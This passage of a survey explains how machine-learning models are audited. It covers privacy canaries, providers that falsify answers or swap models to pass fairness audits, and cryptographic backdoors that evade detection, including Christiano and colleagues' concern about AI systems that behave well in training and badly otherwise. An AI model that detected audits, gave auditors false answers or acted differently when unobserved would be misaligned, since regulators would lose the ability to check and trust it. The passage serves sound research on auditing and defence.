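Interference also affects DP-SGD, which adds together the gradients of many examples. Giving each canary its own weight to change avoids the problem, but limits the number of canaries to the number of weights. In a small simulation with 1,000 weights and a claimed ε of 2, Keinan and colleagues got an average lower bound on ε of 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight. Beyond a certain number, adding canaries did more harm through interference than good. They also propose an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns the right answer after each guess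 and can use it for the next one. In a simplified version of DP-SGD with a single step, this audit kept improving as they added canaries, while the ordinary one got worse beyond five per weight.

### Tighter statistics and faulty software

Yes-or-no guesses discard information, because a canary with a very high score counts no more than one that barely qualified for a guess. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. In DP-SGD, a canary's score is a sum over thousands of steps. Each step contributes random noise and, if the batch included the canary, a fixed signal. Such sums closely follow a bell curve. Let T be the number of steps, q the chance that a batch includes a canary, C the limit on gradients and σ the standard deviation of the noise. After division by √T, the scores of canaries left out average 0 with variance σ², and the scores of included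 canaries average √T·q·C with variance σ² + q(1 − q)C². The auditor estimates both curves from the canaries and reports the smallest ε consistent with the estimates and their margin of error.

With the given settings, the two averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The curves overlap so much that an auditor who guessed on every canary would be right only 78% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of 1.3. The much larger true ε comes from the tails of the curves, where very few canaries fall. An auditor who knows the shape of the curves can calculate the tails from the scores in the middle.

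On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a claimed ε of 8, this raised the lower bound to 6.65. The method of Steinke and colleagues gave 3.33 on the same task, and a 2025 refinement by Saeed Mahloujifar, Luca Melis and Kamalika Chaudhuri gave 4.70. Agrawal and colleagues then deliberately put three errors into the software, modelled on failures others had documented in practice. In each case the software still reported ε = 8.

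| Version of the software | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real gradient limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Batches include each record twice as often as planned | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

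A lower bound above 8 exposes the error. The new method detected all three, and the 2025 method detected two. The method of Steinke and colleagues detected none, and could not have done so with 5,000 canaries, because even 5,000 correct guesses give a bound of only 7.4. To test a claim of ε = 8, an auditor needs about 9,000 yes-or-no guesses, all of them correct.

The tighter bound holds only if the scores follow bell curves, whereas the bound of Steinke and colleagues holds for any algorithm. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that for correct DP-SGD the departure from a bell curve is far smaller than δ. Real scores also matched the predicted curve except in the extreme tails, where there were few scores to compare. A programming error that changed the shape of the curves, rather than their position or width, could still mislead the auditor. The auditor also needs the gradients from every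 step of training, so the developer has to cooperate.

### Canaries that don't get in each other's way

An auditor who can insert only ordinary files and query only the final model depends more on the choice of canaries. Similar canaries interfere with one another. If a model trains on one picture of a cat labelled "truck", its loss on another such picture may fall too, and the auditor may wrongly guess that the second picture was included. IBIS, the method of Dagréou and colleagues, first selects training images that strongly affect the model's loss on themselves but barely affect its loss on the other canaries. It then adjusts the pixels to make each image easier to detect, penalizing pairs of canaries that the model represents similarly.

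In tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the auditor set the threshold so that 5% of the canaries left out of training were wrongly flagged as included. The auditor then detected 31% of included IBIS canaries, 22% of mislabelled images, 15% of canaries from an earlier optimisation method, and 5% of ordinary images, which is the same as chance. The models were trained without differential privacy, so nothing limited their ε, yet an auditor using ordinary images would have found almost no leakage.

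The advantage over simple mislabelling was much smaller (35% against 33%) on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories. In a separate test on models with differential privacy, IBIS canaries did about as well as those from the earlier optimisation method. They took 1.2 hours to make, compared with four or five days for the earlier method.

### Language models

Random strings make good canaries when a model can learn them, but companies often fine-tune language models by training only a small set of added weights, which may not be enough to memorise random text. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the canaries instead. They ask it for emails at a high "temperature", which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The emails are odd enough to stand out but still resemble language. The auditor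 needs to know the general format of the private data but doesn't need to see any of it.

They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries in the training data and another 3,000 kept out. The strangest machine-written emails were the easiest canaries to detect. Canaries made of random tokens were harder to detect unless each appeared 30 times. Less strange emails worked best in a harder test, in which the model had to complete a canary's last ten tokens from its first 50.

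Mitchell and colleagues measure leakage with a number μ instead of ε. A leakage of μ means that telling whether the model trained on a canary is as hard as telling whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. If μ is 1.35, for example, an auditor can detect 75% of included canaries with a 25% false positive rate. They estimate μ at the most revealing threshold and do not prove a lower bound. Their main results are for models without differential privacy, which have no claimed ε to compare with μ. In some of their tests with DP-SGD, every older kind of canary gave a μ below 1.35, but the new ones still revealed a leak.

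Canaries can leak even if an organisation keeps the fine-tuned model private and publishes only text the model generates. Mitchell and colleagues used the fine-tuned model to generate 100,000 emails, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, and tested that copy. They could still detect many of the canaries, and the copy could complete some, although the leakage was much smaller than from the private model.

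Even with an exact ε, the hospital could not predict how many secrets its model will repeat. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned many copies of Llama 2 7B on invented author profiles, all with ε = 8. They varied only the batch size, the number of steps and the size of each step, and kept the models that performed well. When asked which genre each author wrote in, some models revealed more than 80% of the answers and others revealed very few.

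The guarantee still holds, because ε limits the effect of one example at a time and the training file contained several paraphrases of the same facts. But this result makes ε a poor basis for a general standard. A regulator might test one model with ε = 8, find that it doesn't leak secrets, and approve every model with an ε of 8 or less. According to Hu and colleagues, some of those models could still leak far more than the one tested, and the settings that developers choose for better performance often make memorisation worse.

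## Can knowledge of the task expose a provider that gives false answers?

The tests so far only work if the model answering the auditor is the one everybody else uses. The provider, the company that runs the model, can use a different one for the auditor if it knows when an audit is happening. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare this to Dieselgate, in which a car's computer detected the test bench and changed how the engine ran. Spotting an AI audit may be even easier, because regulators usually have to announce one in advance.

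*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scams it found. The library then looked clean to the regulators, although Meta had not adopted the more expensive policy of filtering scams everywhere. People arranged this deception, which makes it a different problem from a model that recognises tests by itself.

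### How few answers a provider has to change

Most research on false answers concerns fairness audits of yes-or-no decisions. The usual measure is demographic parity, which compares the share of positive decisions in two groups:

gap = Pr[yes | group 1] − Pr[yes | group 0]

Suppose an auditor asks a lender's model about 200 men and 200 women. The model approves 120 of the men and 100 of the women, so the gap in approval rates is 0.10, and the auditor tolerates 0.05. Each time the lender falsely reports a woman's rejection as an approval, the gap shrinks by 1/200, so ten false answers are enough to pass. In general, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues show that reducing a gap d to a tolerated level ε takes at least (|d| − ε) × n_min changed answers, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. If the auditor had asked about 360 men and 40 women and found the same approval rates,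 two false answers would have been enough.

The lender can override a few outputs instead of retraining its model. It may not need to do even that if it also supplies the data for the audit. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) looks at providers that hand over a flattering sample, which an auditor can compare statistically with the full data. On one dataset, it found that such samples could escape detection when they made up 10% of the data, but not 20%.

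### Why the auditor's expectations must be secret

To catch false answers, the auditor needs some idea of what honest ones would look like. In the work of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, this is the auditor's prior, a set H of plausible models. F is the set of models with no gap. The auditor checks whether the answers fit a model in F, so that the provider looks fair, and whether they fit a model in H, so that it looks honest.

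They assume that an honest provider's model lies in H, because otherwise the auditor would accuse honest providers. They also assume that H and F overlap, because otherwise the auditor would know that the provider was unfair without asking anything.

Under these assumptions, a prior gives the auditor no protection if the provider knows it. The provider knows F because it knows which fairness measure the auditor uses. If it also knows H, it can pick any model in both sets and give that model's answers, which pass both tests whatever model the provider really uses. An auditor who checks a content-moderation service against a public dataset has this problem.

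The auditor can instead define H as the set of models whose error on a secret labelled sample is below a threshold τ. Since the provider can't see the labels, its best strategy is to assume that its real answers are close to them, and to change as few of those answers as it can to remove the gap. Software for this already exists, because developers use the same calculation to make unfair models fairer.

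Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate how often the auditor catches a dishonest provider by treating a list of n answers as a point in n-dimensional space. The acceptable lists form a ball of radius τ around the auditor's labels, and the fair lists form a flat surface at distance δ from those labels. A dishonest provider replaces its real answers with the nearest fair list, and the auditor catches it if that list is outside the ball. If the provider's real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the detection rate is the fraction of the ball's volume for which the nearest fair list is outside the ball.

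If the correct labels have no gap, δ is zero and the auditor never detects false answers, because moving to the fair surface brings the provider's answers closer to those labels. If δ equals τ, the ball just touches the surface and detection is certain. For values of δ between these, the detection rate depends on δ/τ and n. When δ is a tenth of τ, the rate is about 20% for 100 answers and 98% for 1,000.

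Those figures are probably too optimistic. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the assumption implies that most honest providers make nearly as many errors as the auditor allows. Even a small lie then pushes them over the limit. A provider with a better model makes fewer errors to begin with, so it can lie more before it reaches that limit.

### How much unfairness stayed hidden

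The experiments were less encouraging. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained two kinds of model on Minnesota census data to predict whether someone has a job, and compared results for white people and everyone else. They also trained small neural networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, and compared results for men and women. They then falsified the models' answers using four standard fairness-repair methods. On both kinds of data, the provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was often all of the unfairness.

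They then set a detection threshold and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples. For the smiling attribute, the amount of unfairness a provider could hide fell towards zero. For the other photo attribute and both employment models, the provider could still hide some unfairness no matter how many examples the auditor used.

The difference is how predictable the right answer is. Almost any decent model can recognise a smile, so false answers stand out. Nobody can tell for certain from a person's age, sex and race whether they have a job, and honest models in these experiments got roughly 10% to 20% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The lender's ten false answers were 2.5% of the 400 it gave. The provider can "hide in the noise", as a poster by Godinot (2025) puts it. More examples give the auditor a more accurate estimate of the error rate, but they don't expose a lying provider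 whose error rate is still acceptable.

### When the auditor is wrong about the answers

They set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train. An honest company with a slightly worse model would fail that test. The theory has no false positives only because it assumes that honest providers are in H, and this company would not be. A looser threshold would clear the company but also let more false answers through.

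Wrong labels cause the same problem. If the people who labelled the auditor's posts mistook one group's slang for abuse, a service that moderates those posts correctly will look dishonest. The auditor can reduce this risk by using only posts whose labels are indisputable, but the service may discriminate on other posts.

An auditor can also check whether it gets the same answers as ordinary users, instead of whether the answers are right. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) compares the provider's special interface for auditors with its public website. The two may not match exactly. For example, the audit interface might have a field for gender while the public form has only a name, so the auditor must guess the gender from the name. If those guesses are right 94.2% of the time, an honest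 provider will still produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor accuses the provider only when the number is too high to be chance.

In a simulation, a provider turned 32% of its negative answers about women into positive ones, enough to pass the fairness test. The auditor caught it 70% of the time with 127 comparisons and almost always with about 340. But the auditor must get the error rate of the guesses from somewhere other than the provider, because the provider could overstate it to make its false answers look like bad guesses. The method also fails if the provider recognises the auditor on its public website.

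### Hiding the questions

In August 2026, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues proposed an oblivious audit, in which the provider knows that an audit is happening but not which questions count. It relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which entry was looked up.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large list of inputs.
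2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor picks a random part of the list, retrieves only those answers, and measures the gap.

The auditor also checks a few answers that it already knows. The chance of catching a false one is

Pr[detection] = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where n is the number of answers the provider gives, m is the number it falsifies, k is the number of answers the auditor can check, and q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise any one of those checks. In an oblivious audit, n is the length of the whole list.

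One of the paper's examples uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to predict who will reoffend. The model has a gap of 0.164 between racial groups, and the provider wants to hide half of it. The auditor has 50 checks, and q is 0.8. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 people, the provider falsifies 39 answers, and the auditor's chance of catching the provider is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 39/1,389)^50, or 68%. In the oblivious audit, the list has 2,778 people and the provider falsifies 156 answers, which raises the chance to 90%.

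This increase comes from overcorrection. The provider doesn't know which people the auditor will pick, so to be safe against an unlucky draw, it aims for a smaller gap than the auditor tolerates, in this case a gap of zero. Doubling the list doesn't explain the increase, because the provider could falsify twice as many answers and keep the same proportion.

However, the provider may need fewer false answers than the calculation gives, since that number is enough to pass the fairness test reliably. A normal approximation to the random draw suggests that about 94 would let the provider pass four times out of five. The chance of detection would then be about 75%, not much better than in the ordinary audit. Neither method works well when one group is small. On a set of social media posts where the smaller language group made up 8% of the list, an auditor making 50 checks caught the provider less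 than 3% of the time, even in the oblivious audit.

The formula also requires the auditor to know what the provider tells ordinary users, which may not be the correct answer. The COMPAS model was right only 67% of the time, so an auditor who compared its answers with what the defendants did would find many mismatches even if the provider were honest.

### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also answer truthfully during the audit and switch to a different model afterwards. If the new model gives the same answers to the audited questions, asking them again won't reveal the switch. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied whether it helps the auditor to know what type of model the provider uses, such as a decision tree of a certain depth.

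It can help if the model is simple. A model that separates approvals from rejections with a straight line has few ways to fit the answers it has already given, so those answers limit what it can do elsewhere. A high-capacity model can fit almost any pattern of answers. In the extreme case where it can fit every pattern, one answer reveals nothing about the next. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that the gaps still possible after the audit then cover a range of width

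2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. Before any questions the width is 2, because the gap can be anything from −1 to 1. After the auditor has asked about 10% of each group, it is still 1.8. The formula depends only on how many people from each group the auditor chose, so no clever choice of questions can beat random sampling.

They also tested about 500 configurations of four kinds of model on three small tabular datasets. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate configurations were fairly easy to audit. But a provider that wanted to evade the audit could usually switch to the configuration that was hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

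*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much a company can widen the gap after an audit of B people. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap, and s_max the size of the larger group. Whichever B people the auditor chooses, the company can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s_max. Suppose a lender has 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants, and approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. It can widen the gap by rejecting the 2,500 approved women and approving the 2,000 rejected men, so N is 4,500. Even if the auditor asks about 500 people who are all among these 4,500, the lender can change the other 4,000 decisions and widen the gap by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9.

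No real lender would want that model, and the calculation assumes a model that can fit any pattern of answers. Verma and colleagues tested simple classifiers and neural networks, which allowed less manipulation, though larger audits didn't eliminate it.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates from the provider. In *AudiFair*, Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) describe one such certificate, a cryptographic proof that a model is fair which doesn't reveal the model. For 10,000 examples and a model made of 100 small decision trees, the provider took 42 seconds to produce the proof and the auditor took two seconds to check it. But the provider has to cooperate, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) adds that most of this research assumes the auditor is trustworthy, when the auditor could be working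 with the provider.

### Was the model trained on the right population?

A hospital might want to know whether a dosing model for American patients was trained on data from a representative group or mostly from white patients. In Juarez and colleagues' method, the auditor knows the population the training data should come from. The auditor trains other models on data from that population, using the same learning algorithm and number of examples, and compares the audited model with them.

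If a company trained an income model only on men, the model will tend to be more accurate than a balanced model on men and less accurate on women. The auditor trains a balanced model, queries both, and fits a simple classifier to predict which model produced a batch of results. A rule such as "the more accurate model is the company's" will work for men and fail for women. The auditor measures this difference between the groups, which matters more than the classifier's overall performance.

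Some difference will arise by chance. To find out how much, the auditor repeats the procedure many times with a second balanced model in place of the company's. The auditor raises an alarm only if the company's model produces a larger difference than 90% of these trials did, which makes the false positive rate 10%.

Juarez and colleagues tried the method on two models. One predicts income from Californian census data, and the right population for it was half men and half women. The other predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the right population for it was half white and half Asian patients. The table shows how often the audit detected the wrong mix, compared with a simpler test that only checks for a large difference in accuracy between the groups.

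| Share of men or white patients in the training data | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, full audit | 98% | 80% | 41% | 24% | 15% |
| Income, simpler test | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Warfarin, full audit | 100% | 82% | 38% | 24% | 12% |
| Warfarin, simpler test | 100% | 63% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The audit works when one group is nearly absent, but at 60% it does little better than the 10% expected by chance. The simpler test fails on income because the model was more accurate on women even when men made up 90% of its training data. On one set of face photographs, however, the simpler test detected 99% of cases and the full audit detected 64%. When Juarez and colleagues changed the source of the photographs but kept the same mix of young and old faces, the full audit raised an alarm 8% of the time, so the change of source did not register as underrepresentation.

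A false positive rate of 10% is high for a journalist who wants to accuse a company in public. The method also assumes that the women missing from the company's data resemble the women in the auditor's data, and that the auditor has the right population in mind. A mistake about the population matters in ordinary fairness audits too. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that if the largest error in the auditor's probability for any event is α, the measured gap can also be off by α. In the lending example, an error of 0.05 would be as large as the whole gap the auditor tolerated.

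Juarez and colleagues argue that a company can't reliably recognise their audit, because the queries look like ordinary use and there aren't unusually many of them. This is plausible for a journalist with a normal customer account, but not for a regulator who has to announce the audit, since the company could then answer with a different model. Even without false answers, a company could make the test less sensitive. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model for fairness to make the mix of its training data harder to infer. This is meant to protect privacy, for example by stopping an insurer from working out what kind of patients a hospital treats, but it would also hide an unrepresentative training set from an auditor.

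## Can a hidden trigger be found when the input distribution is known?

A provider can hand over its real model and answer every question truthfully, yet still have hidden something in the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly builds in a backdoor that approves any applicant who changes a few digits of an application in the right way, and it sells this as a service. The bank knows what ordinary applications look like and can test the model on as many as it likes. Against some backdoors, that knowledge doesn't help the bank judge the model as a whole, but it can still help the bank judge a single application.

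### A backdoor that no questioning will find

One way to build such a backdoor is with digital signatures, a standard tool for proving who wrote a message. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short code, the signature, from the message. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key.

The company adds a signature check to the model alongside the ordinary loan classifier. The check treats the main contents of an application as the message and some unimportant digits as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the signer chose. Otherwise, it gives its ordinary answer. To get a loan approved, the company signs the application and writes the signature into those digits.

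Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler backdoor that replaces the signature with *n* secret yes-or-no checks. A given application passes all of them with probability 2^(−*n*), so if *n* is 128, an auditor who tries random applications needs about 10^39 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor. With signatures, choosing the applications carefully doesn't help either, because finding any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would mean forging a signature. Even an auditor who has seen many doctored applications can't make a new one.

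The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption most of modern cryptography also depends on. The result holds for any distribution of inputs and any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature, so it covers large neural networks. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers.

An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check but still could not find an input that passes it. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network as three identical copies that vote on the answer. A small change to any single weight can't change the majority, so the gradient is zero and ordinary fine-tuning changes none of the weights.

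### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

Another construction by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model based on random Fourier features. Given an input *x*, which is a list of numbers, the model computes many features of the form

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))

where ⟨g_i, x⟩ means multiplying each number in *x* by the matching number in g_i and adding up the results. The trainer draws the numbers in g_i from a bell curve and b_i evenly from between 0 and 1, and never changes them. Training sets only the weight of each feature in the final sum. The model approves the loan if the sum is positive.

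A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers *s* and draws each g_i from a slightly different distribution, in which ⟨g_i, s⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to an application then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, so that

φ_i(x + s) ≈ −φ_i(x)

Every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval. Most of the numbers in *s* can be zero, so the application barely changes.

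To detect the backdoor, the auditor would have to tell the doctored g_i from ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that doing so is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve these problems, even on a quantum computer, and they base new encryption methods on that belief.

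The trainer here uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random number generator. Proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would therefore not rule out a backdoor. The auditor would also have to supply the random numbers or have some other assurance that they were random.

This result is much further from modern AI than the one about signatures. It covers networks with a single layer of random features that training never adjusts, and a similar construction covers another single-layer design. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof relies on weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives the auditor something definite to compare them with. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can recover *s* by subtracting one from the other. Copying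 it may be unnecessary, since an outsider without *s* can efficiently find input changes that work better, according to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller set of *m* numbers. The other layers can have any design, provided that small changes in their input never cause very large changes in their output, and large changes never cause very small ones. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like the pixels of an image. Again, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer. Whatever test the auditor runs, even with unlimited computing power, the probability of any given result differs between tampered and honest models by at most about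 √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses a million numbers into 100, this bound is 1%.

This backdoor is a secret list *z* such that the different inputs *x* and *x* + *z* get almost the same output. The trainer could use it to cause a false match, for example. Honestly trained models contain such lists too, but nobody can find them efficiently. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find one by trying every possibility, but finding one would not show that anybody had tampered with the model.

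The large models in use today don't have a fixed random first layer. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, put a backdoor into two common types of image network. It survived five standard defences unless they made the model unusable, but its undetectability is only a conjecture. They also describe backdoors that Draguns and colleagues built into language models, whose triggers nobody can efficiently find, even with the weights. An auditor might still see that the model had been altered. A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues does give undetectable backdoors in language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues note that it is far too slow for practical use and that even the backdoor-free models it covers must contain scrambled programs.

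### A game the auditor can win

Since nobody can reliably tell whether a whole model has a backdoor, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can recognise the trigger when the model receives it. The paper models this as a game between an attacker and a defender, using functions with yes-or-no outputs. Both players know a class F of allowed functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

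1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs. (This ε has nothing to do with privacy.)
4. A hidden coin flip decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender also gets a full description of the function, and can draw as many random inputs as it likes and see how that function answers them. It then accepts or rejects the input.

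The defender wins if it accepts an ordinary input or rejects the trigger, so it can win half the time by guessing. If the defender has f\*, it never sees f's outputs.

The defender can win the game because the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f. Suppose F contains keypad locks that each open for exactly one code out of a million. If the attacker could see x\* before choosing f, it could choose an f that opens for x\* and an f\* that opens for some other random code. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would almost always get a lock that opens for one random code, along with a different code that doesn't open it, so it could only guess which case it was in.

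In the real game, the attacker has to choose f first. The trigger then almost certainly doesn't open f, so f\* has to open for it. The defender gets a lock and the one code that opens it. This would happen by chance only once in a million times, so the defender rejects.

### How the voting defence works

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the functions in F are, which is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which F contains a function for every possible combination of yes and no answers. Rules like "approve if income is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because such a rule can approve or reject any single applicant but can't approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer one. Models that compare a weighted sum of nine numbers with a threshold have a VC dimension of 10.

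Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The chance approaches 1 if and only if ε = o(1/VC(F)), which means that ε times the VC dimension shrinks to zero. If ε is that small, the attacker can change the answer on x\* only by choosing a very odd function. A function learned from random samples would probably not reproduce the oddity.

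The defence uses this. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is 0.00001, so the attacker can change the answer on one input in 100,000. The defender draws 999 random inputs, runs its function on them, and uses the results to predict the answer on the suspicious input. A classical learning method predicts from *m* − 1 examples with an average error rate of at most VC/*m*, which here is 10/1,000, or 1%. The defender repeats this 100 times with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

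If the function is clean, at most 1% of predictions are wrong on average. At most 2% of inputs can therefore have half or more of their predictions wrong, so the false alarm rate is at most 2%.

If the function has a backdoor, the defender is learning from the backdoored function f\*, but a sample of 999 inputs has at most about a 1% chance of including one on which f\* differs from the clean function f. The other samples look exactly as if they came from f, so they lead to predictions of the clean answer, which conflicts with f\*'s output on the trigger. The defence fails only if at least half of the predictions are wrong, which requires at least a quarter to be wrong because of contaminated samples or at least a quarter because of ordinary learning errors. Contamination almost never affects a quarter of the 100 samples, and ordinary errors affect a quarter of the predictions for at most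 4% of triggers. Averaging this 4% with the 2% bound for the case without a backdoor gives a failure rate of at most 3%, so the defender wins at least 97% of the time.

Larger samples give better predictions but are more likely to include a changed input. With about 20,000 inputs per sample and a few thousand votes, the guarantee rises to about 99.85%. With 200,000 inputs per sample, most samples could include a changed input, and the vote could be wrong. The argument also depends on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose x\* would choose an input that the learning method gets wrong.

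The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for large neural networks, because their VC dimension is usually at least of the order of the number of weights. If the VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee that Christiano and colleagues prove would be better than guessing only if the attacker changed the model's output on fewer than one input in 30 billion. A backdoor that requires a long password easily meets that condition, but the learning method takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on such a model.

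### When computing power is limited

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from samples, the voting defence also runs efficiently for that class. Defence is harder for functions that are easy to run but hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing if F contains all circuits of reasonable size, meaning roughly any program that runs in reasonable time. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

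The attacker starts with a scrambled program f that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking answer to each input. After seeing x\*, the attacker makes a reduced key that works for every input except x\*. The backdoored program f\* is also scrambled, but it contains the reduced key and a hard-coded wrong answer to x\*.

A third program, with the reduced key and the *right* answer to x\* written in, helps explain why the defender can't detect this. It behaves exactly like f, so the scrambling makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f\* only in the written-in answer, and nobody can tell whether that answer is right without the full key. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win, because f\* differs from f on only one input out of an enormous number.

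Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but that a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger. Knowing how the model was made could therefore help an auditor even when knowing the input distribution doesn't.

Decision trees are an exception, because the defender can catch the trigger without learning anything. A decision tree routes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the answer. If every feature of the input is an independent fair coin flip, a share 2^(−*k*) of inputs reaches a leaf that is *k* questions deep. Suppose x\* reaches a leaf at depth *k* in the clean tree and one at depth *k*\* in the backdoored tree. The trees give different answers on every input that reaches both leaves,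 and at least a share 2^(−(*k* + *k*\*)) of inputs does. This share can't exceed ε, so at least one of the leaves is very deep. It is probably the backdoored tree's leaf, because a random input rarely reaches such a deep leaf in the clean tree.

The defender therefore only has to check how deep the input goes. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and an ε below one in ten billion, rejecting every input that reaches depth 17 wins at least 99% of the time. This check needs no samples and takes no longer than running the tree once, but the proof requires the coin-flip distribution.

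Christiano and colleagues hope for similar checks on neural networks that would look at how a model arrives at its answer. Looking only for rare events inside the model may not work. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula in which every component receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so none of these combinations is rare enough to look unusual.

Their interest in backdoors comes from a worry about AI systems that behave well during training and badly when signs of training are absent. In that case nobody draws the trigger at random, so the theorem doesn't apply. The voting defence might also fail because it relearns the function from samples, and learning is what produced the bad behaviour.

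### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A tax evader writes his own return, so the input isn't a random draw from the population of returns. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues study a setting where the attacker provides the model and chooses the input, but doesn't control that population. Their method combines the model's answers to other inputs in a way that limits the attacker's influence, without looking for a backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

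The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, we pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it to add the two results. Each of the three sums is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

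For a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, the method works as follows:

1. Pick two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input. Choose them so that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input.
2. Ask the model for its answers at both points, and extend the straight line through those answers to the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times and take the median.

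The method never uses the model's answers to the suspicious input or to inputs near it, which the attacker may have corrupted. A simpler defence adds random noise to the input and averages the results, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the answers in a large enough neighbourhood.

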